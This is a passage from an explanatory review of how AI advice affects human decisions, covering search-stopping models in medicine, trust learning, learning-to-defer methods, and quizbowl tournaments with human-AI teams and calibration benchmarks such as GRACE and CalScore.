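Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, had already proved the result for two states and two actions, with the same reward for being right in either state and entropy as the measure of uncertainty. Chen and colleagues extend it to any number of actions, any payoffs and a much wider family of search costs. Boyacı and colleagues also found that a machine's input can make people work harder, especially when they are under time pressure or multitasking. Suppose a hurried doctor is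 80% sure of a diagnosis and finds search worthwhile only when their confidence is between 25% and 75%. Without advice, the doctor acts at once, but if an 80% accurate AI disagrees, the doctor's confidence drops to 50% and they start searching.

### Concentrated shutdown

With three possible states, even a flawless AI can make decisions worse. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may be low-risk (probability 0.3), contraindicated, meaning treatment would do harm (0.6), or severely ill (0.1). Treatment is worth 1 to a low-risk patient, −3 to a contraindicated one and 3 to a severely ill one, and not treating is worth 0. If the doctor treated everyone without looking further, the average payoff would be −1.2.

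Without an AI, the doctor buys an imperfect test before deciding. The AI, in contrast, picks out every severely ill patient and makes no mistakes, but doesn't distinguish between the others. The next table multiplies out the treatment rates in each case:

| Patient | Share of patients | Payoff from treatment | Treated without AI | Contribution to quality | Treated with AI | Contribution to quality |
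|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 30% | 1 | 44.5% | 0.133 | 0% | 0 |
| Contraindicated | 60% | −3 | 1.4% | −0.026 | 0% | 0 |
| Severely ill | 10% | 3 | 85.6% | 0.257 | 100% | 0.300 |
| All | 100% | | | 0.364 | | 0.300 |

Average quality falls by 17.6%. The AI helps severely ill patients whom the doctor would have missed, and it spares a few patients a contraindicated treatment. But the doctor no longer looks for low-risk patients, so they lose more than the others gain.

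Among patients the AI doesn't flag, one in three is low-risk. A perfect test for these patients would add 0.33 to the average payoff but cost 0.64, and every cheaper test would also cost more than it adds, so the doctor stops searching. Before the advice, testing was worth its cost because it could also identify severely ill patients, who gain three times as much from treatment. Chen and colleagues use the term "concentrated shutdown" for cases like this, where searching would be worthwhile without the AI, but any message from it makes the doctor sure enough to stop.

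After search costs, the doctor's own payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.30, so the doctor would welcome this AI and, if the hospital asked, would say that it helped. To notice the loss, the hospital would need to track how many follow-up tests its doctors order and how low-risk patients fare. The result holds under small changes to the numbers, but the paper doesn't estimate how many real decisions resemble the example.

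Improving the AI a little may not help. If it showed its flag for a random half of patients, quality would be 0.332, and extending the flag to everyone would lower quality to 0.300. Quality recovers only when the AI starts to distinguish low-risk from contraindicated patients. To return quality to 0.364, the AI would have to give a full diagnosis for about 21% of patients and the flag alone for the rest. A full diagnosis for everyone would raise quality to 0.6. Chen and colleagues prove that quality can fall and then rise in this way wherever a harmful AI exists.

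Making advice easier to understand can have a similar effect. In another example, interpreting the AI's advice also takes effort. When interpretation is effortless, people take in all of the advice, search less, and reach a quality of 3.47. When it takes enough effort, they ignore the AI, do their own research, and reach 3.71. At some levels of effort in between, quality is slightly lower than when interpretation is effortless, because people take in only part of the advice, but enough to stop searching.

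When search costs are based on entropy, free advice can't leave the searcher worse off after costs, because a given test costs no more on average after the advice than before it. This doesn't hold for every cost function. Chen and colleagues keep the treatment payoffs but change the probabilities, the AI and the measure of uncertainty, and find a case in which advice lowers decision quality by 22.5% and the doctor's payoff after costs by 21.1%. Being able to ignore free information usually protects a person from being harmed by it, but here the advice changes the doctor's starting belief, and the cost of a test depends on that belief. Whether real search costs behave like entropy therefore matters to anyone who assumes that users will at least not harm themselves by using advice.

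### Attention dilution

Advice can also lead people to look for evidence in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues describe triage with three urgent categories, each with a probability of 12.7%, and one routine category with a probability of 62%. Classifying an urgent patient correctly is worth 30, and classifying a routine patient correctly is worth 5. Evidence is hard to obtain, so a nurse can do little more than guess.

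Without an AI, the nurse never answers "routine", because guessing one of the urgent categories is worth 3.8 on average and guessing "routine" only 3.1. The nurse searches only for evidence that tells the urgent categories apart, which raises quality to 4.59. The AI's message raises the probability of a routine case to 70% four times out of five, and otherwise lowers it to 30%. After the more common message, the nurse answers "routine" about 85% of the time and makes little effort to distinguish the urgent cases.

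The advice raises the value of an immediate guess from 3.8 to 4.2. But search then adds only 0.37 on average, compared with 0.79 without the advice, so quality after search falls from 4.59 to 4.57. The paper calls this "attention dilution", because a common, low-stakes category draws effort away from rarer and more serious ones. The loss is only 0.6%, so the example is better evidence that the effect exists than that it is large.

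In classification problems with entropy costs, advice can lower average quality only if there are at least four categories and the rewards differ between them. This result doesn't cover the treatment example, because the doctor doesn't have to name the patient's state and the same treatment suits both low-risk and severely ill patients. A tossup is closer to the equal-reward case, since every right answer earns 10 points. However, the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because a player can't choose which clue to hear next and may prefer not to answer.

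### People who don't know how good the AI is

Chen and colleagues assume that the person knows the AI's accuracy and updates by Bayes' rule. Real users often do neither, and then even the two-state guarantee fails. For example, on the question where the person searches until they are 90% confident, if the AI is right 60% of the time but the person believes it is right 92% of the time, they accept every answer without searching and average 4 points instead of 8.5. Someone who counts the same clues twice, once directly and once through the AI's answer, makes a similar mistake.

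Real doctors might also keep testing unflagged patients when an ideal doctor would stop, just as volunteers bought too many samples when they were expensive. The extra tests would protect low-risk patients at the doctor's expense. The theory therefore can't predict how much less real people will search, so laboratory experiments have to measure it.

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) presents a model in which users may never learn how accurate an AI is, even with unlimited cases. A doctor decides whether to biopsy each of a long series of patients, using their own judgement and a machine's recommendation, without knowing whether the machine is better or worse than they are. Only a biopsy reveals whether the patient was ill, so the doctor updates their trust in the machine only when they order one.

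To see how this distorts learning, suppose that a better machine recommends a biopsy for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, while a worse machine does so for 70% and 20%. The machine is in fact the better kind, and 5% of patients are ill. The doctor trusts it enough to follow every recommendation. Out of 1,000 patients, we would expect the following:

| Machine recommends | Patient is | Patients | Effect of each case on the odds that the machine is better | Doctor learns the outcome |
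|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Ill | 45 | × 1.29 | Yes |
| Biopsy | Healthy | 95 | × 0.50 | Yes |
| No biopsy | Ill | 5 | × 0.33 | No |
| No biopsy | Healthy | 855 | × 1.13 | No |

The doctor sees 95 false alarms and only 45 hits, and each false alarm lowers trust in the machine more than a hit raises it, so trust falls. If the doctor could also see the 855 healthy patients the machine correctly cleared, trust would rise.

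Once trust is low enough, the doctor follows their own judgement and biopsies some patients against the machine's advice. Many turn out to be healthy, which is evidence that the machine is accurate, so the doctor's trust recovers and they start following it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle repeats forever when the illness is rare enough. With the numbers above, rare enough means affecting less than about 23% of patients.

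The opposite mistake can occur when illness is common. If more than about 44% of patients are ill, a doctor who follows a machine that is worse than she is sees many hits and relatively few false alarms, but doesn't see the cases it misses. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* shows that she may become permanently convinced that the machine is better than she is.

The doctor in the model ignores patients whose outcomes they never see, which de Véricourt and Gurkan call verification bias. A perfect Bayesian would do better, because the share of patients for whom a machine recommends a biopsy is evidence of which kind of machine it is. Because so much is at stake for each patient, the doctor also always chooses what seems best for that patient, even if another choice would teach them more about the machine.

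Researchers often attribute persistent overruling to "algorithm aversion", a general mistrust of machine advice. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a press release about the work, de Véricourt argues that people may overrule good machines simply because they haven't been able to learn how to use them. To separate these explanations, a study would need to record which outcomes each person saw as well as how many recommendations they overruled. Quizbowl teams face a milder version of this learning problem after muting an AI. They can no longer see when it would have buzzed, but its suggestions on bonus questions still give them some evidence of which questions it can answer.

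### Machines that decide when to hand over

A machine that can hand cases to a person must also decide when to defer. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) considers a machine that manages a patient's treatment over many steps and can pass any step to a doctor. Waiting too long to hand over may allow irreversible harm, while handing over too early wastes the doctor's time. Earlier methods treated each step separately and considered only its immediate result.

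Their method, Sequential Learning-to-Defer, compares handing over now with waiting at least one more step. Let $V_{\text{expert}}$ be the expected long-term outcome if the doctor makes the current decision, and $V_{\text{machine}}$ the outcome if the machine does. Both values allow for later handovers, so $V_{\text{machine}}$ plays the part of a continuation value. The machine hands over when

$$P\big(V_{\text{machine}} < V_{\text{expert}} - c\big) > \tau.$$

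Here $c$ is the penalty for involving the doctor and $\tau$ is a safety threshold. The probability reflects uncertainty about how patients respond to treatment. The method estimates it by drawing many plausible models of that response from past records and calculating the share in which handing over now does better. Joshi and colleagues suggest a smaller $c$ in intensive care than for chronic illness, so that the machine hands over more readily.

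They tested the method in an artificial environment, in a diabetes simulator and on two questions about HIV treatment, using records from 32,960 patients. They compared it with a version that considers only the next reward. Higher values are better, but they aren't comparable between rows:

| Test | Machine alone | Expert alone | Next reward only | Full method | How often the full method hands over |
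|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | −1.80 | 5.49 | 5.58 | 8.03 | 51% |
| Diabetes | 13.20 | 34.24 | 36.82 | 36.93 | 40% |
| HIV, first question | 5.84 | 14.12 | 9.67 | 14.79 | 34% |
| HIV, second question | 3.29 | 5.63 | 4.59 | 8.75 | 46% |

The artificial test shows why looking ahead can matter. The machine makes poor choices in three states where rewards are still good, which makes it more likely to reach a state with a reward of −5. When handovers carry no penalty, the full method hands over in the earlier states. The version that considers only the next reward waits until the bad state, when it is too late to avoid the loss. In the diabetes simulator, treatment takes effect quickly, so the two versions do about equally well.

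The combination of machine and expert can beat the expert alone because each is better in some situations. On the first HIV question, however, the combination's lead over the expert is within the margin of error. The diabetes test used a computed treatment policy in place of the clinician, and the HIV tests used standard therapies as the alternatives, so none of the tests involved doctors making live decisions. The method also assumes that whoever takes over follows the expert policy exactly. A doctor who takes over a case suddenly might need time to catch up, which would strengthen the argument for handing over early.

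Later work changes what the machine can hand over and the penalty for doing so. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) deals with outputs that a model builds piece by piece, such as text. In one version, an expert supplies individual pieces, and an early correction can prevent errors in later ones. In another, the machine picks a point from which the expert completes the rest of the sequence.

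*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) allows for experts whose accuracy changes over time. Its method hands a case to the expert when the expert's current accuracy is at least as high as the machine's. If a radiologist tires during a shift, the same scan might go to the radiologist in the morning and stay with the machine in the evening. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), experts can handle only so many cases, so the penalty for handing one over depends on how busy they are. The system also learns only from human feedback on the cases it has handed over, and that feedback arrives late. As in the example of the doctor and the biopsies, the evidence about the system's performance comes from a sample that its own decisions have selected.

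*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a machine that pays for an expert's answer before seeing it and can then correct it. For example, a forecaster who always predicts temperatures that are too high may still be worth consulting if the machine learns to subtract the error. If $h$ is the machine's own prediction and $M$ the expert's, the final prediction is $M + \Delta(M-h)$, where $\Delta$ is a correction that the machine learns from past answers.

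Early on, the correction is poor, so a useful expert can seem not worth the fee. If the machine then stops consulting that expert, it gets no more of their answers to improve the correction. To avoid this, the method gives extra weight to experts who might still prove worth the fee, so it keeps consulting some whose results so far are disappointing. In tests on four data streams, it had lower total costs, including fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

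## Quizbowl tournaments with human–AI teams

Stopping theory describes when an ideal player would trust an AI. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) studied how real players behave by giving them a computer teammate that suggested answers to tossups but couldn't buzz. The player watched its guesses change as the question appeared word by word, and chose when to buzz and what to answer.

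The computer was a search engine that looked for the Wikipedia page or old quizbowl question that best matched the words read so far. It proposed the matching answer and updated its guesses every four words. The screen could show three aids: the top ten guesses with their scores, the passage behind the top guess, and highlighting on the matched words. Feng and Boyd-Graber randomly switched each aid on or off for each question, so they could compare the same player's results with and without it.

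Feng and Boyd-Graber recruited 40 quizbowl enthusiasts as experts and 40 novices from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. After dropping people who had answered very few questions, they had 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices. Without aids, the novices buzzed much later than the experts. With aids, they buzzed at about the same point as the experts but were less accurate. The experts did not buzz significantly earlier with aids, but they got more answers right early on. Feng and Boyd-Graber concluded that the novices trusted the computer too much and couldn't tell its good suggestions from its bad ones.

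One tossup shows how an aid could speed up an expert. The answer was Thoreau's essay "Civil Disobedience", and the computer displayed a passage about his refusal to pay a poll tax. Three experts who saw the passage answered correctly before the halfway point, while nobody without it answered correctly until 72% of the way through. On another tossup, the computer correctly proposed Copernicus and displayed a passage saying that a preface to his book "was not actually by him". The question was about that preface, but three experts rejected the answer, perhaps because the "not" confused them.

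The experts raced against each other while the novices played alone, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of skill from that of competition. Without a rival, the novices would have scored best by hearing every clue. They may have buzzed early because they wanted to finish a paid task sooner.

Feng and Boyd-Graber also estimated how much each aid improved accuracy. Highlighting helped the experts most, and the passages helped the novices most. These estimates control for when players buzzed, but the aids made people buzz earlier, so the estimates leave out any accuracy that players lost by answering after fewer clues.

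*Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026) describes a match in May 2019 in which four former *Jeopardy!* champions beat the University of Maryland's system by 190 points to 160. Computers have since become much better at quizbowl. On a recent set of questions, AI got about 70% right and people about 55%.

### The 2025 tournaments

In June 2025, Gor and colleagues held two tournaments, one in person and one online, in which the AIs could buzz for themselves. The 23 human players had from one to more than seven years of competitive experience. They formed nine teams of up to three people, and each team added two AIs for each game. The tournaments had 24 games in all, each with 20 tossups and up to 20 three-part bonus questions.

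Outside developers built the 16 AIs during a four-week open competition. Some of the AIs made a single call to a language model such as GPT-4o. Others made up to four, for example to have one model check another's answer or adjust its confidence. The AIs' accuracy on the tournament questions ranged from 30% to 80%.

Teams chose their AIs in a draft before each round, with the lowest-scoring team picking first. At the start, they knew the AIs only by nicknames such as "Magicarp", so they had to judge each AI by its play. Their choices soon reflected performance. In the in-person tournament, the rank correlation between an AI's popularity in the draft and its tossup points was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. Online, it was 0.60, which was not statistically significant with only eight AIs. The in-person teams also talked to each other about the AIs, so they didn't rely only on their own observations.

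The draft kept the games close, but it makes the teams harder to compare because strong teams picked later and so tended to get worse AIs. A strong team that trusted its AIs less than a weak team did may have had good reason to.

### Muting as a stopping problem

Teams could mute an AI before a game or between questions, but couldn't unmute it during that game. Muting is therefore a stopping problem in which the evidence is about the AI instead of the question. Each buzz shows more about how good the AI is, and the team must decide whether to mute it now or risk another wrong buzz to learn more.

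The break-even accuracy of one in three assumes that nobody would answer the tossup if the AI didn't buzz. Suppose instead that the AI's human teammates would win the tossup half the time without it, for an average of 5 points. A right answer from the AI then adds 5 points to that average, and a wrong one leaves them 10 points below it. To break even, the AI now has to be right two thirds of the time, even before counting what the other team gains from a wrong buzz.

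In the tournaments, 29.4% of AI buzzes were wrong, compared with 20.0% of human buzzes. An AI that is right 70.6% of the time is only just worth keeping under these assumptions. The AIs' overall accuracy was probably lower, because this figure leaves out buzzes that muting prevented.

Suppose that a new AI is equally likely to be a good one, which is right on 90% of its buzzes, or a poor one, which is right on 40%. A good AI adds 3.5 points per buzz on average and a poor one loses 4, so the next buzz loses the team 0.25 points on average. If the AI has ten buzzes left, the team should still let it answer at least once, although muting it would be better if only one buzz remained. The chance that the AI is good rises to 69% after a right answer and falls to 14% after a wrong one. Keeping the AI only if its first answer is right gains the team an average of 6.7 points over the ten buzzes.

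With these numbers, a miss on the AI's first buzz justifies muting it, but a miss after three right answers doesn't, because the AI still has a 65% chance of being good. Watching an unknown AI is also worth less near the end of a game, when few buzzes are left to use what the team learns. If the AI has only one buzz left, the team should mute it.

### How well teams timed their mutings

Gor and colleagues compared the roughly 150 times that teams muted an AI with the choices of an "oracle" that knows every question and every AI buzz in advance. A team can mute an AI at 20 moments in a game. For each moment, they estimated how many tossup points the team would have scored with the AI on and with it muted, and the oracle chose the timing with the highest total. They left out the effect on bonus questions. Part of the calculation is guesswork, because nobody knows what the people would have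 scored without the AIs' wrong buzzes.

Eight of the nine teams scored more tossup points per game by muting their AIs at times than they would have by always leaving them on. These teams captured 79% of the gain the oracle could have achieved. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost useful buzzes.

The timing of the mutings looks much worse. Only 9% matched the oracle's timing, while 73% came later and 18% earlier. The early ones were 9.8 questions early on average, about half a game. Gor and colleagues take this to mean that over-reliance on the AIs was common but mild, while under-reliance was rarer and more severe.

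However, a team with an ideal stopping rule would produce much the same pattern. In the example above, six out of seven AIs that miss their first buzz are poor. The oracle would usually have muted those six before the game began, so a team that mutes them after the miss does so later than the oracle. The seventh is a good AI that had bad luck, and the oracle would usually keep it for much longer, so the team mutes it much earlier than the oracle. To show that people misjudge AIs, researchers would need to compare teams with a rule that uses only what the team had seen when it decided.

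The paper also reports that the average muting came 3.4 questions *earlier* than the oracle's, which doesn't fit its other figures. If 18% of mutings were 9.8 questions early, they can make the average only 1.8 questions earlier, and the late mutings make it later again. The appendices don't explain the discrepancy, and Gor and colleagues' preprint has the same figure. It may be a mistake for 3.4 questions *later*. The late mutings would then average about 7 questions late, which would fit their description as the smaller errors. In any case, the figure is weak support for the paper's suggestion that teams abandon AIs too soon.

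There is better evidence that teams responded to what they saw. An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether its team would mute it. Teams also muted AIs up to 30% more on topics where the AIs struggled, such as music and spatial reasoning, and left them on for literature and military history. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describe a music tossup about Clara Schumann on which people often waited cautiously, while AIs buzzed confidently with Liszt or Chopin.

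### Adopting answers on bonus questions

Bonus questions are not incremental. The team hears a whole part of the question and gives a first answer before it sees the AIs' suggestions, so the results show whether people trusted an AI but not how early they would have trusted it. Only the muting and buzzing data provide evidence about timing.

Gor and colleagues recorded 1,440 bonus answers:

| Whose answer | How often it was right |
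|---|---|
| The team's first answer | 42.6% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.2% |
| The better AI on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.5% |
| At least one of the team and the two AIs | 80.5% |
| The team's final answer | 81.4% |

The final answers were more accurate than those of the people or the AIs alone. At least one of the two AIs had the right answer on 77.5% of questions, and people supplied a right answer that both AIs lacked on only another 3%, for a total of 80.5%. People contributed more by choosing well between the AIs. They also sometimes worked out an answer that neither they nor the AIs had proposed, so the final accuracy can exceed 80.5%.

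In about half of all cases, the team had no first answer or wasn't confident in it, and it then took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. These decisions were easy because the team had no confident answer to give up, so they reveal little about how a team would weigh an AI's advice against its own opinion.

Gor and colleagues report under-reliance of 3.7% and over-reliance of 1.5%. The main text doesn't give the number of cases behind either rate. The preprint gives 998 and 666. No answer can belong to both groups, because the team's first answer is wrong in one and right in the other, but the two counts add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 recorded answers.

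A chart in the published appendix has more plausible counts. It misprints its percentages as a hundred times too large, but the corrected values match whole numbers of errors:

| Who agreed at first | Team wrong, right answer available | Team kept its wrong answer | Team right | Team dropped its right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and both AIs | 5 | 1 (20%) | 398 | 0 |
| Team and one AI | 25 | 18 (72%) | 184 | 3 (1.6%) |
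| The two AIs, against the team | 200 | 2 (1%) | 7 | 0 |
| Nobody | 284 | 15 (5.3%) | 52 | 6 (11.5%) |
| All cases | 514 | 36 (7.0%) | 641 | 9 (1.4%) |

By these counts, under-reliance was nearly twice as common as the main text states. The over-reliance rate is also higher than it looks, because in 398 of the 641 cases both AIs had given the same correct answer as the team, leaving no wrong advice to follow. Without those cases, the rate is 9 out of 243, or 3.7%. Teams still under-relied more than they over-relied, but nine errors are too few to say much about what causes over-reliance.

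Maryland Today's *Humans and AI Join Forces* reports that the researchers expected players to rely too much on the AIs and were surprised by how often skilled players trusted their own knowledge and were right. Carroll's later article states that the study found people believe in themselves less than they should, but the error counts suggest the opposite.

Over-reliance did happen, though. QANTA describes a bonus question about distances between capital cities. The answer was Luxembourg City, and teams had discussed Luxembourg but moved towards the AIs' suggestions of Bonn and Brussels. QANTA also lists a question about objects in Bruegel's *Peasant Wedding* as a case of misleading advice. The answer was bowls, but the AIs suggested loaves of bread and pies, and the people had been considering pies. That advice may have made a wrong answer more tempting, but it didn't displace a right one,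 so it wouldn't count as over-reliance.

### When an AI agrees with a wrong answer

Half of the 36 missed opportunities came from 25 cases in which one AI backed the team's wrong answer and the right answer was also available. Teams usually kept their wrong answer in these cases, which Gor and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. The reported rate is 60.7% in the abstract, 57.6% in the introduction and 72% in the chart.

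But keeping the answer was usually the right decision. When one AI backed the team's first answer, that answer was right in 184 of 209 cases (88%). A team that always kept such an answer would be following a good rule, yet its under-reliance rate would be 100% in the 25 cases where the answer was wrong. A high error rate among cases selected because the team was wrong is therefore not enough to show bias. The teams may also have been biased, but researchers would have to show that they ignored signs that could have distinguished wrong answers from right ones, such as a better explanation from the other AI.

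The other rows of the table also suggest that teams responded sensibly to agreement. When both AIs agreed on an answer different from the team's, the team was right in 7 of 207 cases, and teams that were initially wrong switched 99% of the time. According to the paper's text, over-reliance rises above 10% when the AIs agree on a wrong answer, but the chart shows no over-reliance in the seven cases it counts. The rate above 10% is for cases in which the team and both AIs all gave different answers.

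One of the researchers also watched recordings of the games and noted why teams changed their answers. In 54.8% of the decisions, teams followed an answer that both AIs had given, and they were right every time. This is weak evidence of how far to trust agreement between the AIs, because the analysis included only cases where the team or an AI had proposed the right answer. If the team was wrong and the AIs agreed, the AIs had to be right.

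In another 35.0% of decisions, people used their own knowledge to choose between the suggestions, and 92.4% of those choices were right. They seldom relied on the AIs' stated confidence, and when they did, they were right only 52.3% of the time. Judging by the preprint, whose figures differ slightly, that 52.3% is based on only about a dozen decisions.

About 30 of the 39 missed opportunities in the preprint came from teams that were confident in their first answer. This makes sense if confident people need stronger evidence to change their minds, but it also means that an AI's help is most likely to be wasted when people don't realise they need it.

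### Explanations and learning

Explanations seem to have helped when they pointed to something in the question. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an AI's explanation cited specific clues. In one game, the AI Magicarp was 95% confident in the players' answer, while another AI was 80% confident in a different one. A player trusted the second AI's citation more because it came from the text of the question. The team switched to that AI's answer despite its lower confidence, and was right.

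Gor and colleagues then tested 57 features of explanations, one at a time, to see how well each predicted whether an AI was right and whether people chose its answer. GPT-4o's ratings of how well an explanation showed understanding of the question predicted correctness with 76% accuracy. People's choices were easier to predict from surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotation marks (70%). According to the paper, citing evidence was the only feature that ranked highly for both.

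The evidence about people's choices is thin, however, because it comes from only 90 decisions. Of the 57 features tested, some would predict 90 decisions fairly well by luck. Citing evidence predicted the choices with only 58% accuracy, which is hard to distinguish from chance in a sample this small. The researchers also did not vary the explanations at random. An AI may cite clues more often when the question is easy or when its answer is correct, so the citations themselves may not have persuaded people.

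Teams appeared to get better at using AIs during the tournaments. When their two AIs disagreed, they picked the right answer 27.1% of the time at first and 87.5% by the end. Picking at random would have given about 50%, so the teams seem to have learned which AI to believe. But some of the improvement may come from easier questions or better players, because each round had a different theme and the later rounds were knockout games, which removed the weaker teams. The preprint gives the final figure as 75.0%, which suggests that the figure is based on only a few answers.

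Teams that were good at answering questions weren't always good at using AI. One of the strongest teams often relied on it too little, one of the weakest often relied on it too much, and teams in the middle had the best balance. This resembles the contrast between experts and novices in 2019, but with only nine teams it could easily be chance. The study collected 1,440 answers from these teams, which each played for about two hours. Answers from the same team are likely to be similar, so the study provides much less information about how people differ than 1,440 independent answers would.

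The error rates also depend on the questions and the AIs. Writers designed the questions to exploit known weaknesses in AI, which gave people more reasons to mute than an ordinary tournament would. The AIs used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best models. A current model would probably make fewer wrong buzzes, so leaving it on would more often be the best choice. Its mistakes might also be harder to notice, because a team would have fewer of them to learn from.

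### The 2026 tournaments

QANTA scheduled another pair of tournaments for June 27 and 28, 2026, one in person and one online, with questions that combined text and images. It doesn't appear to have published results for the human teams.

Under the new format in QANTA's *Rules Overview*, people see a tossup's image while the moderator reads the accompanying text, but computers receive the image only after that text is finished. The delay allows for human reaction time. An AI may buzz later than its teammates partly because it received the image later.

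QANTA now also lets a team unmute an AI at half-time, so a team that mutes a good AI after a few unlucky misses can bring it back for the second half. This would make early muting less risky in the worked example, but the team would still have to decide whether to bring the AI back without having seen how it would have buzzed while muted.

The option to buzz on a computer's behalf could produce more useful data, because it would record the point in a question at which people trusted the AI. The muting and bonus data from 2025 do not record this.

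Developers of the AIs have a separate incentive to answer early. Under QANTA's *Computer Rules*, a system earns 10 points for a correct answer, plus 3, 2 or 1 more for committing in the first, second or third quarter of the question, and another 2 for committing at the first opportunity. These bonuses are small compared with the 10 points, so a system with a poor guess should usually wait.

*Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (Das and Provath, 2026) describes the system that topped the leaderboard for computers. It used separate AIs for tossups and bonuses. While developing the bonus AI, Das and Provath found that long or hedged explanations made people less willing to take its suggestions, so they had it give short answers with brief reasons. Short answers may help a team that has only a few seconds to decide, but they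 could also make people more willing to accept wrong answers. The leaderboard results don't show which effect is larger.

Das and Provath's tossup AI, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, had to give the probability that its answer was right. They set the threshold for buzzing at 90%, far above the break-even figure, because guesses below that were often unstable. They also told the AI not to base its confidence on an isolated number or measurement, because doing so had led it to buzz too early on science questions. Even with these precautions, only 72.5% of its buzzes were right, whereas a teammate who trusted its stated confidence would have expected at least 90%.

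## Tests of whether AI confidence is reliable on partial evidence

Benchmarks can reveal overconfidence like that of Das and Provath's AI before people play alongside a model. The tester gives the model the opening of a question, then adds one clue at a time, recording the model's answer and confidence at each step. The results show how often the model is right at each level of confidence when it has seen only part of the question.

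### GRACE

GRACE, the benchmark that includes the Van Gogh tossup, has 243 questions containing 1,236 sentences of clues. The writers could see GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after each sentence. Sung and colleagues told them to keep the model wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence and encouraged clues that drew confident wrong guesses. On a question whose answer was "three", an editor replaced an early clue about the number of characters in the name of a Chinese classic because it led the model to the right answer.

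Seventeen human teams then played 93 matches, 55 against a model (GPT-4, GPT-4o or Mistral-7b-Instruct) and 38 against each other. The models couldn't listen and interrupt, so the researchers worked out beforehand when each would buzz. They gave each model longer and longer openings of a question, adding about 13 words at a time. The model buzzed once the probability it assigned to the wording of its answer passed a threshold, about 97% for the GPT models and 95% for Mistral.

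Sung and colleagues chose these thresholds to give a model the best chance of beating an average player on ordinary questions. GRACE's questions are much harder for models, so the same thresholds were probably too low, which may explain some of the early wrong buzzes.

### How CalScore works

Expected calibration error pools answers from many questions, so it can't identify the questions on which a model is most misleading. Sung and colleagues designed CalScore to give each question its own score. CalScore also counts an error more heavily when few people know the answer, because people are then less likely to notice the error.

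At clue $t$, let $c_t$ be the model's confidence, and let $g_t$ be 1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The product $g_t c_t$ is close to 1 for a confident right answer and close to −1 for a confident wrong one. If $h_t$ is the share of people who have already answered correctly, then $1-h_t$ is the share who have not, and CalScore uses it as the weight for that clue. The next step is to average the weighted products over the question's $T$ clues:

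$$x = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)\,g_t\,c_t.$$

This average lies between −1 and 1. A rescaled S-shaped curve converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and subtracting that number from 1 makes lower scores better:

$$\text{CalScore} = 1 - \frac{\sigma(x)-\sigma(-1)}{\sigma(1)-\sigma(-1)}, \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Suppose that a model answers a three-clue question as follows:

| Clue | Model's answer | Confidence | $g_t c_t$ | People who have answered correctly | Weight | Weighted product |
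|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 80% | −0.80 | 10% | 0.9 | −0.72 |
| 2 | Wrong | 60% | −0.60 | 40% | 0.6 | −0.36 |
| 3 | Right | 90% | +0.90 | 80% | 0.2 | +0.18 |
| Average | | | −0.17 | | | −0.30 |

Putting −0.30 into the formula gives a CalScore of 0.66, compared with 0.59 without the weights. The weights make the score worse because the model's only right answer came when most people already knew it.

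The example follows the paper's description of $h_t$, but the paper's formula divides correct human buzzes by all human buzzes so far. If only one of ten teams has buzzed, and it was right, that formula gives 100% instead of 10%, and the clue gets no weight.

CalScore also measures more than calibration. A model that always stated zero confidence would score 0.5 (lower is better), beating all six models that Sung and colleagues tested, the best of which was GPT-4 at 0.588. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected value of $g_t c_t$ is $c_t(2p-1)$, so a model does best by stating 100% whenever $p$ is above one half and 0% whenever it is below. A model gets its best expected Brier score by stating $p$ itself. A model that was always right and fully confident would still score 0.20 on the example question, because CalScore also depends on what the people know. CalScore is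 therefore better for finding questions that mislead models than for deciding how far to trust a stated confidence of 70%.

### People and models on the same questions

Sung and colleagues concluded that people were less accurate than the best models but better calibrated. GPT-4o was right 9% of the time after a fifth of the clues, 32% after three fifths, and 54% after all of them. For most of a question, three quarters of the people they tested were less accurate than the top models. However, most human teams had a better balance of right and wrong buzzes than the models in the matches.

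That comparison takes its accuracy figures from fifteen individuals who took a survey, but its buzzes from teams, who could draw on several people's knowledge. The survey alone is a cleaner test. After every clue, players gave a guess and said whether they would buzz. When their guess was right, they usually said they would buzz more than half the time, while the models' buzz rate stayed below 45%. When their guess was wrong, they were typically less likely than the models to buzz. These players were better than the models at telling their right guesses from their wrong ones. A difference in buzzing thresholds can't explain this pattern, because lowering a threshold makes both right and wrong buzzes more common.

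The human players were not asked for a probability, so "better calibrated" means only that they chose better moments to buzz. The two GPT models also buzzed based on the probability of their wording, which was the less reliable of two available signals. GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.353 with that signal and 0.224 when the researchers asked it to state its confidence. The human advantage was also weaker against GPT-4o than against GPT-4. Sung and colleagues report that GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than people in every subject, while GPT-4 had a worse one in every subject. The GPT-4o version dates from 2024 and the GPT-4 version from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence of how people would do against current models.

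### A simple threshold beats evidence accumulation

If an AI's stated confidence is reliable, a simple stopping rule may be enough. *Calibrated Confidence Is Hard to Beat*, a 2026 paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, tested a rule of buzzing when the model's stated confidence passed a fixed level. With GPT-4o, on 150 tossups that people had written to be hard for AI, the rule averaged 9.84 points per question.

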